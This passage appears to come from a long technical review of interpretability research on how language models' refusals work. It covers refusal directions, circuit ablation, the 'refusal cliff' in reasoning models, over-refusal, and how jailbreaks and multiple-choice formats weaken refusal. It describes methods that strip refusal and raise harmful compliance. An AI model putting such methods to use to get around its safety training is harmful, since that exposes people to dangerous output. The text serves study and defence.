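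Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to six heads in the later layers, each of which writes part of the instruction to add one. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Someone who scored only ordinary arithmetic would see accuracy rise to 100% and conclude that the six heads had been overriding correct answers.

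The same heads are useful elsewhere. They help the model encode letters with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and answer multiple-choice questions when the examples shift every answer by one letter. They also help with addition in base 8, where the digits run only from 0 to 7. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts for each of three kinds of base-8 sum:

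| Kind of sum | Right answers, intact | Right answers, six heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as in base 10 (60 + 16 = 76) | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits differ (13 + 35 = 50, not 48) | 16 | 0 |
| Only the last digit differs (25 + 16 = 43, not 41) | 14 | 0 |

Ablating the heads fixes seven errors on the first kind of sum and removes every right answer on the other two. The model isn't good at base 8, but the ability it has depends on these heads. They differ from Halawi and colleagues' false induction heads, which are in a different model and copy labels instead of applying a rule. But both groups let examples in the prompt change the answer, so removing false induction heads could well remove right answers too.

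### Simplifying a weight matrix

Researchers can also remove part of a component. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how well the input matches the direction v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and outputs that amount of the direction u. The strengths, called singular values, run from largest to smallest. Truncation keeps only the first few pieces, which gives the closest approximation to W with that many pieces.

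A weak piece can still decide an answer. Suppose one piece has strength 5 and raises the score of "Spain", while another has strength 1 and raises the score of "the". If an input matches the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.5, they contribute 1.0 and 1.5, so the answer is "the". Deleting the weaker piece changes the answer to "Spain".

Sharma and colleagues searched for the matrix and amount of truncation that most improved a model on a given task, using 20% of the questions for the search and the rest to measure accuracy. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, truncating a single matrix raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Across three models and eight tasks, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations, but many gains were small. Llama 2's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions, for example, rose from 35.6% to 37.6%. In six of the 22 combinations where accuracy rose, the loss got worse.

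Truncating matrices in late MLP layers produced the largest gains, and GPT-J improved most on facts that were rare in its training text. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak pieces, the model tended to give either a common word such as "the" or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that conflicting answers in one matrix combine to produce a generic word. Truncation also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting its training text, increasing its perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

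Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that MLP layers tend to learn which words commonly follow the last word, while attention heads use the rest of the text. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B gives "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. Truncation lowers "the" to 2.7% and raises "Spain" to 30.0%. The original model continues with "the north of Spain", so it was not really wrong. Adding "the country of" to the prompt also makes it answer "Spain", with no change to the weights.

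To test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences in which a certain token is followed half the time by a word the model can work out from the context, and half the time by a fixed generic word. The trained model correctly gives each word a probability of about 50%. Without its second MLP layer, it gives the word from the context a probability of about 98%.

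On the text the model learned from, that change would raise the loss at these positions from about 0.69 to at least 1.97, because the model would give the generic word a probability of at most 2% even though that word is right half the time. The change looks like a large improvement if only the word from the context counts as right. The MLP layer improves the model's predictions overall, much like the head that carried the conflict between two tasks in Nguyen and colleagues' small model.

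Chen and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the MLP layer learns the generic word first. After one training step with equal learning rates, its push towards that word is larger than the attention layer's by a factor of roughly the vocabulary size. Pythia 1B learns in the same order, favouring "the" after about ten training steps and starting to solve the indirect object task only after about 2,000.

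On GSM8K math problems, the benefit of truncation depended on the prompt. With one worked example, truncation raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, it lowered the accuracy of all three models tested by 0.4 to 2.7 points. The intact Phi-3 scored 82.7% with eight examples, higher than any truncated version, so better prompting improved its accuracy more than truncation did.

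## Does refusal work by suppression?

By the time developers train a chat model to refuse requests, such as those for help with malware, it has usually learned much of the relevant material from its training text. There are three main accounts of how safety training deals with this existing ability.

On the first account, safety training changes the weights that produced harmful text so much that the model can no longer write it. On the second, the model keeps the ability but lowers the score of harmful text, much as head 10.7 lowers the score of a repeated word. On the third, the model learns to detect a certain kind of request and start a refusal, while the components that could have written the harmful answer stay intact but unused. The second account is suppression in the strict sense, and the third is a form of gating.

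### Why outputs can't settle the question

Suppose a model can only comply or refuse, and its logits before safety training are 2 for complying and 0 for refusing. Training could add 5 to the logit for refusing or subtract 5 from the logit for complying.

| | Logit for complying | Logit for refusing | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 2 | 0 | 88.1% |
| Refusal raised by 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.7% |
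| Compliance lowered by 5 | −3 | 0 | 4.7% |

The two kinds of training give the same result because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and in both cases the logit for compliance is 3 below the logit for refusal. The same is true with more options, since raising the refusal logit by 5 gives exactly the same probabilities as lowering every other logit by 5. A researcher therefore can't tell which of the two happened from the model's answers, no matter how many they collect.

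Evidence from inside the model can distinguish three ways training might produce refusal. If training erased the ability to write harmful text, changing a few activations shouldn't bring back competent harmful text, because the change contains almost no information about how to write it. If training lowered the score of harmful text, some components should reduce that score, and they should have little effect when there is no harmful text to suppress. If training installed a switch that triggers refusal, some signal should form while the model reads the request. Adding that signal while the model reads a harmless request should make it refuse, even though there is no harmful text to suppress.

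More than one account may be true, and different kinds of safety training may work differently.

### Toxic text after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how training makes GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one toxic and one non-toxic. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the other, while discouraging large departures from the original model. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

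Training hardly changed the weights. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the model, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. This was also true of the MLP neurons that raise the scores of swear words. Those neurons were less active after training because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them. When the researchers made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before training.

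The similarity of the weights is weak evidence against erasure by itself, since many tiny changes can add up to a large one. The recovery is much better evidence, because making seven neurons more sensitive could not have taught the model to be abusive. But it doesn't show that DPO worked by quieting those seven, since a tenfold increase in their sensitivity might overwhelm a defence anywhere in the network.

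In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO reduces toxicity by damping toxic neurons, using GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so damping toxic neurons is an incomplete explanation.

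The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, while the others pushed more, so the net reduction is the difference between two large opposing totals. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, based on whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. Among these neurons, DPO lowered the activations of those that point towards toxicity and raised the activations of those that point away from it.

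Setting all four groups of neurons to their levels after DPO reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 for DPO itself. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 0.507 to 0.138, lower than DPO's 0.191. The intervention could reduce toxicity more than DPO because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted toward toxicity.

The second account fits toxic language well. Toxic words score lower because many neurons now add slightly less to those words' scores or subtract slightly more from them. But no small group of components accounts for most of the reduction. In Llama, about 239,000 neurons contribute to it, so a search that removes up to three heads would be unlikely to undo it.

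But this isn't refusal. These models continue a piece of text in cleaner language, and they don't decline to continue it.

### A direction that controls refusal

The best-known evidence on refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction in activation space along which harmful and harmless instructions differ, and used it for two tests.

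In the removal test, the researchers deleted this direction from the models' activations and gave them 100 harmful instructions. The intact models refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, the models refused far fewer and often wrote text that a safety classifier judged unsafe. In the addition test, the researchers added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

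Removal had little effect on general ability, with one exception. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), math word problems (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
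| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, perhaps because the benchmark includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss.

The removal test is strong evidence against erasure. The researchers deleted one direction out of thousands and gave the models no examples of harmful answers, so whatever the models then wrote came from abilities they already had. The result of the addition test is better explained by a switch than by score-lowering, because a list of yoga's benefits contains no harmful text to suppress.

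It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and Gemma's odd warning about yoga fits that interpretation. Either way, the model's response depends on a signal about the request.

Some of their results also suggest that the direction isn't the only thing that produces refusal. On another set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised Qwen 72B's harmful compliance rate from 8.5% to 78.0%. Llama 2 70B's rate rose from 0% to only 4.4% when the model had its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Without that prompt, the rate after removal was 62.9%, so something about how Llama 2 handles such instructions evidently kept it refusing when the prompt was present.

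*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals that come from an instruction to refuse everything. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, a single direction controlled the safety-trained refusals about as well as several directions did. Even five directions could not reliably control the instructed refusals. Refusals that look the same to a user can therefore depend on different parts of the model.

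### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also refuse for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern crime or hate speech. Others concern questions with missing information, requests for things the model can't do, or harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

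Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals differed, with some directions making the model point out that it wasn't human and others making it talk about harm or the law.

Some of this similarity comes from the test itself. Joad and colleagues aimed for strengths at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful requests, and at that level the directions have little room to differ.

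Removing directions revealed larger differences. The researchers counted how many harmful requests each model stopped refusing, out of those it normally refused. Removing a direction for a single kind of refusal ended between 0.9% and 73.5% of these refusals in Qwen 7B, and at most 14.1% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 87.1% in Qwen and 81.1% in Gemma. This suggests that the kinds of refusal share a core, with additional parts for particular kinds. The researchers found the same structure when they broke the activations down into smaller features.

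### Larger Qwen3 models need more than one direction

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports a clearer limit to the single-direction account in Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the harmful compliance rate after removing one, three or five directions.

| Model | Intact | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
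|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Other ways of finding a single direction did no better than 23% in the 8B model and 6% in the 14B model. Removing up to ten random directions left both models refusing as before, so general damage doesn't explain the increases. Damage may explain part of the increase in the 1.7B model, where removing random directions raised the rate from 22% to 45%.

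Only the first direction clearly passed the addition test. In the 8B model, adding the second direction produced some refusals but soon made the text meaningless, and adding any of the other three had almost no effect. These extra directions may support refusal without being able to trigger it.

Size alone can't explain the difference between these models and the earlier ones, since a single direction had a large effect on the much larger Qwen 72B. The cause could be the written reasoning or a change in safety training, and Winninger's experiments don't separate the two.

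The compliance rates are also uncertain because other language models grade the answers, and even people find this grading hard. Winninger gives the example of a model that complies with a request to explain how to make a bomb but names soap as the main ingredient. The model has stopped refusing, but it hasn't shown any dangerous knowledge.

### From recognising a request to refusing it

If refusal works by a switch, recognising a type of request and choosing a response to it should be separate steps. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a comparison of four chat models that supports this. Probes could identify politically sensitive questions from the activations of all four models with 94% to 99% accuracy. But when the models answered in Chinese, one produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while another gave accurate answers in 88%.

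Frank then looked for the attention heads that connect the two steps. In Qwen3 8B, a head in layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, attends to the sensitive words, and several heads in later layers strengthen a signal towards refusal. The gate contributes less than 1% of the direct effect on the score for refusing and ranks 292nd out of 1,152 heads on that measure, so a search for heads with large direct effects would miss it. But ablating it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads Frank tested. Two smaller models showed a similar pattern.

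The effects on what the models wrote were much weaker. Phi-4-mini refused 30 out of 30 harmful requests with and without its gate head. Intervening on 26 heads reduced this to 18. In Gemma 2 2B, even a broad intervention only reduced refusals from 30 to 29. Backup heads like the ones in GPT-2 small may compensate for the missing heads, or the gate may be one of many routes from recognition to refusal. MLP layers also carry part of the signal. So there is reasonable evidence for a switching process, but nobody has found a single head that works as the switch.

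### What sets refusal off

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests, an error known as over-refusal. These mistakes are useful evidence because they reveal what the mechanism responds to.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training links refusal to everything in a harmful example, including its harmless wording, which they call a refusal trigger. One training request is about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. With the harmful part removed, it becomes a request about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

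The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Before this training, it refused 3.6% of harmful requests that had been reworded to be harmless. After training on refusals alone, it unsurprisingly refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, the model still refused 71.4% of the harmless rewordings. The rate fell to 45.4% for rewordings that kept only the general idea of the original. The closer a harmless request was to the harmful training examples, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

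Xue and colleagues also trained the model on the harmful requests mixed with about 22,000 ordinary ones. It then refused 95.8% of GSM8K's math problems, up from none. When they replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones based on the refusal triggers, it refused only 1.0%, but the share of harmful requests it complied with on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

The solution to a math problem contains no harmful text, so lowering the score of harmful text can't explain these refusals. The model had learned a general habit of refusing that extended far beyond harmful requests. This is an extreme case, since commercial chat models don't refuse most math problems, but it shows that a model can learn to refuse without learning what is harmful.

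Mistaken refusals also differ from justified ones inside the model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The direction for mistaken refusals varied from task to task, and its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for justified ones. Removing the direction for justified refusals cut those refusals from 68% to 20%, but reduced the mistaken ones by less. A developer who used this method to fix over-refusal would weaken the model's safety more than they reduced its mistakes.

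A narrow signal may trigger justified refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the signal behind refusal is almost at right angles to the model's broader representation of right and wrong. In OLMo 3 7B, swapping activations between 42 pairs of requests indicated that refusal depends on a simple harm signal and makes little use of that broader representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusals also seemed to draw on broader moral content.

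### Knowledge that survives and refusal as a habit

On this evidence, refusal is mostly a switch, although it has many parts and may vary between models. The model seems to refuse mainly because another response scores higher than the harmful answer, much as alanine scored higher than methionine in the repetitive protein chains. Strict suppression describes the training against toxic language better than it describes refusal. Erasure explains neither, but how much harmful knowledge survives is still an open question.

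In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They also wrote open-ended versions of the questions, without the four options. The models refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. In multiple-choice form, they were about as accurate on the questions they had refused when open-ended as on those they never refused, so a refusal was not evidence that the model didn't know the answer.

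Picking the right option is easier than producing an answer, and a model can sometimes do it by elimination. The results therefore show that the models retain some knowledge, but not that they could give usable instructions. The prompt also told the models to reply with a letter, and the researchers read only the first token, so the models had little opportunity to refuse.

The activations suggest that the refusal mechanism hardly responded to questions in multiple-choice format. For questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and about 0.036 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. Qwen showed the same pattern, but much more weakly.

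Epifantsev and colleagues also ablated ten heads that help Llama write the answer letter. The probability of a token that often opens a refusal, such as "I", rose from less than 1% to about 5%, while ablating random heads changed it little. Choosing a letter and refusing seem to compete, but ablating the letter heads restored only a small part of the refusal, and "I" can also begin an ordinary answer.

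Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated the two abilities more directly by finding weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and setting them to zero. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Harmful answers became much rarer, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. General ability mostly survived, with the largest loss in following instructions.

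The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Conversely, impairing refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Refusal also depended on a few neighbouring layers, while harmful answers depended on weights spread more widely through the network. We would expect these results if refusal is a separate mechanism that controls whether the model uses its ability to write harmful answers.

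Removing these weights left much of the knowledge in place. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the models' harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the right form but no usable content. Developers who want to remove the knowledge itself have to try other methods, such as unlearning, which a later section covers.

Still, safety training seems to change the ability to write harmful answers as well as teach the model to refuse. Orgad and colleagues could not remove harmful answers from models without safety training unless they gave up much more general ability than in safety-trained models. They also tested copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at different stages of training. Before preference training, removing weights reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more, and the reduction disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. From preference training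 onwards, the reduction remained even without refusal. The researchers had no comparison model that received the same amount of further training without the safety content, so they can't be sure that safety training caused the change. If it did, it gathered part of the ability to write harmful answers into a small set of weights without erasing it.

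## How refusal itself is suppressed, and what this means for jailbreaks

Refusal is also a capability, so the rest of a network could in principle suppress it, just as it might suppress arithmetic. Researchers have claimed that this happens in models without safety training and in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The idea is also relevant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, because some jailbreaks seem to weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

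### Refusal before safety training

Base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not yet to be safe assistants, still refuse some harmful requests. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, report refusal rates of 48.0% for Llama 3 8B, 35.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 15.6% for Mistral 7B. The training text probably contains many refusals, including some by earlier chatbots. Developers can also deliberately add text about safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut a base model's harmful compliance rate on one test from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%.

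Yu and colleagues looked for a small part of each network that produces the refusals. They gave a switch to every row of the weight matrices in the MLP layers and left all the attention heads on. They then trained the switches, with the weights frozen, to minimise

(circuit's error on refusals) + (remainder's error on harmful answers) + (penalty for size)

The "circuit" is the model with only the chosen rows switched on, and the "remainder" is the model with only those rows switched off. Each error is the loss on sample replies. The first term rewards a circuit that can produce refusals by itself, and the second rewards a remainder that produces harmful answers. Without the second term and the penalty, the search could keep most of the network.

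Each resulting circuit contained less than 1% of the rows. On harmful requests from a different dataset, all three circuits always refused and all three remainders never did. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain a complete but weak refusal circuit.

### What the masks were trained to do

The two error terms reward the 100% and 0% outcomes. The test requests were new, so the masks had not just memorised the training examples. But a network that begins every reply with "I cannot help with that" would also pass this test.

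The search used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and no harmless requests. The test of the isolated circuits used about 50 requests, again all harmful. These results therefore give no evidence that the circuits can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The isolated circuits might refuse too often, much as Jedryszek and Crook's protein circuit predicted methionine far too often once it was isolated. The other 99% of the rows may limit refusal to the requests that call for it.

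The mask also involves more than enough choices to create the behaviour rather than uncover it. Llama 3 8B has about a million of these rows, and choosing 10,376 of them amounts to about 84,000 yes-or-no decisions, compared with about 25 for Nguyen and colleagues' choice of three heads. Specifying a stock refusal of ten tokens takes at most 170. The search needed only 50 training steps, which suggests that refusal was already easily available in the network, but a short fixed phrase may also be easy to build from scratch. Running the same search on a network with reset weights, or for some other stock phrase, would help to separate these explanations.

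Independent searches on the same model also found rather different circuits. Their average overlap, the number of rows in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their rows. Randomly chosen circuits would share about 1%, so the searches repeatedly find some of the same rows, but more than half of each circuit is replaceable.

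The ablation results are stronger evidence that the shared rows matter. Yu and colleagues ablated each circuit, as well as one random set of rows of the same size, and tested the models on 159 other harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, circuit ablated | Refusals, random rows ablated | Harmful compliance, intact | Harmful compliance, circuit ablated | Harmful compliance, random rows ablated |
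|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.8% | 0.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect clearly depends on which rows are missing. In Qwen, the random ablation produced more than half of the rise in harmful compliance, so its refusals seem fragile in general. The Mistral model in this test was also instruction-tuned, so it isn't a base model.

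Ablating one refusal circuit almost eliminated refusals, which is puzzling if the model contained several complete ones, because the others should have kept working. Perhaps all the circuits depend on the rows they share, or perhaps the search picked rows whose loss disables refusal generally, since the second error term favours such rows. Either way, the experiment shows that refusal in base models depends on particular weights, but not that the rest of the network suppresses a working ability to recognise harm and refuse.

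### Safety training confined to the circuit

Yu and colleagues also used their circuits for safety training. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, changes only the rows in the circuit. Ordinary safety training can change weights throughout a network, which may be why it sometimes damages other abilities. The table compares Safety Circuit Alignment with ordinary training and with training the same number of random rows, all using examples of refusals. "Disguised" requests are harmful ones worded to resemble harmless ones.

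| Model | Rows trained | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused | Compliance with disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 50.3% | 0.8% | 64.5% |
| | Ordinary training | 17.0% | 18.8% | 50.5% |
| | Random rows | 18.9% | 2.8% | not given |
| | Circuit only | 5.7% | 1.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 34.0% | 5.2% | 61.5% |
| | Ordinary training | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.5% |
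| | Random rows | 20.8% | 5.6% | not given |
| | Circuit only | 6.9% | 6.8% | 47.5% |

Training random rows also avoids most of the mistaken refusals, so that benefit comes largely from changing fewer weights. But the choice of rows matters for harmful compliance, which averaged 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random rows over four training runs on Llama. It was also lower with the circuit on the other two models. General ability barely changed, and no benchmark score fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

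Circuit training taught Llama to refuse requests that look harmful, but it left a serious weakness. Llama still complied with 62.0% of the disguised requests (last column), almost as many as before any safety training. The advantage over random rows also depends on the type of training. When the researchers trained Qwen with DPO instead, both methods cut harmful compliance on the main test to zero, but the circuit version refused 17.6% of harmless requests, compared with 8.0% for the random version.

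### A refusal score that drops just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) make a more direct claim of suppression in reasoning models in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, then read the probe's output, which they call the refusal score, at each token of the reasoning.

In several models with poor safety records, including two small models trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the score rose during reasoning about a harmful request and stayed high. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Models that refused more reliably, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues call the drop a "refusal cliff" and conclude that something suppresses these models' initial intention to refuse.

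This result is weaker evidence about refusal if the probe detects harmful topics instead. Its examples of refusals came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and its examples of normal answers came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. A probe that detected only harmful topics could separate the two equally well, and its score might fall at the end of the reasoning because the closing tokens carry less information about the topic.

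This is a known problem with such probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful requests mostly learn trigger words and patterns in how people phrase instructions, and that simple methods based on short word sequences perform about as well. Yin and colleagues' probe did transfer to a second set of harmful requests, but this doesn't show whether it detects refusal or topic. A better test would use harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

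Yin and colleagues also tested the cause by ablation. They multiplied each attention head's output at the cliff by the probe's weights to measure how much that head raises or lowers the score. A small number of heads, mostly in later layers, lowered it strongly. Ablating 3% of heads cut compliance with harmful requests to below 10%. Before ablation, the two DeepSeek-based models complied with 32.0% and 31.2% of the requests in one test.

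This evidence comes from changes in the model's own answers, so it doesn't depend on what the probe reads. But Yin and colleagues count any answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, and they warn that ablating many heads can make a model's text collapse into nonsense. Such a model would look safer on this measure. Ablating random heads and testing the models on harmless questions would help rule this out.

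The heads might also be passing on a decision instead of overriding one. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often, so something in the reasoning contributes. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in written reasoning, includes a category in which the model notes that it should refuse and then argues for complying. Heads that carried such a conclusion forward to the answer would lower the refusal score too. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that models often encode the decision to comply or refuse early in the reasoning. In those cases, the cliff may only be where the probe first detects an earlier decision.

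A small amount of training repaired much of the problem. Yin and colleagues picked the 700 examples with the largest drops from a safety dataset of about 40,000. Training on these lowered the two models' harmful compliance on the same test to 5.0% and 3.0%, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% for the whole dataset. Scores on a hard test of general knowledge fell by about 1 point with the small set and about 2 with the full one. This is consistent with the models already being able to recognise most harmful requests, but it could have occurred even if no group of heads was suppressing refusal.

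### Recognising harm without refusing

It is hard to tell whether the probe detects harmfulness or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

Researchers compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn, activations clustered by the model's response, so accepted harmful requests were grouped with accepted harmless ones. The model apparently detects harm first and determines its response slightly later.

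Each position gives a direction in activation space, and adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To check that the directions differ in meaning, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. When they added the refusal direction instead, the answer usually stayed "No".

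A commenter on a blog post, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pointed out a flaw in this test. "No" answers the question, and a model that was really refusing would decline to answer it. Zhao replied that the refusal direction may just promote words that express refusal, whatever their meaning in context. The result still supports a distinction between the two directions, but leaves open whether these models have any general concept of declining.

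Zhao and colleagues found that on some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Further training that made models accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a similar gap across 18 languages. Probes could often detect harm in requests that the models still answered.

This looks more like gating than suppression in the strict sense. The model has the information it needs to refuse, but that information doesn't trigger a refusal.

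### Jailbreaks affect the two signals differently

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals during successful jailbreaks and found that the pattern depends on the kind of jailbreak. In Llama 3.1 8B, one kind left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal, as in Zhao and colleagues' account. Another pushed the harmfulness signal below its level for ordinary harmless requests, yet the refusal signal was active. A third left both signals close to their levels for harmless requests.

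The middle case counts against the idea that jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal, because the model complied even though the signal was present. In Qwen2.5 7B, both signals stayed moderate to high for two of the three kinds, so they evidently don't determine the response by themselves. Chua and colleagues computed the directions by contrasting AdvBench with UltraChat, the same two datasets used for the refusal-cliff probe, so the directions could partly reflect topic or style.

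Chua and colleagues then measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the replies. The harmfulness signal returned, strongly for two kinds of jailbreak and moderately for the one that had looked harmless. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. This finding is weaker than it may seem, because by then the harmful words are part of the text the model is reading. It is still useful, because a defence could act at that point even if the request had not been flagged.

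### Why a multiple-choice format weakens refusal

A prompt can weaken refusal without any attempt to deceive the model. Epifantsev and colleagues, whose tests of hazardous knowledge appeared in the previous section, also traced how the model processes the two question formats layer by layer. They used a tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

When Llama 3.1 8B answered open-ended questions that it tended to refuse, the probability of a word that opens a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the probability of the right letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of the refusal word never rose. Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that the model settles on a letter quickly, and that this suppresses the refusal, which develops more slowly.

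The order of the layers is a problem for this explanation. The heads ablated to test it are in layers 24 to 31, but the refusal signal was already about three times weaker at layer 11. Later layers can't affect earlier ones while a model processes a prompt, so something before these heads must have weakened the signal. The letter heads may still compete with a refusal at the output, which would explain why ablating them brought back a little refusal in Llama, although it brought back none in Qwen3 8B.

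Another experiment points to the cause. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the refusal word had a probability of about 50% when the prompt listed the options but didn't specify an answer format. The probability fell to about 5% when the prompt asked for only a letter. Part of that fall is automatic, because asking for a letter makes every ordinary word less likely as the first token. But the weaker signal at layer 11 suggests that gating is also involved, with the format affecting whether the refusal mechanism engages.

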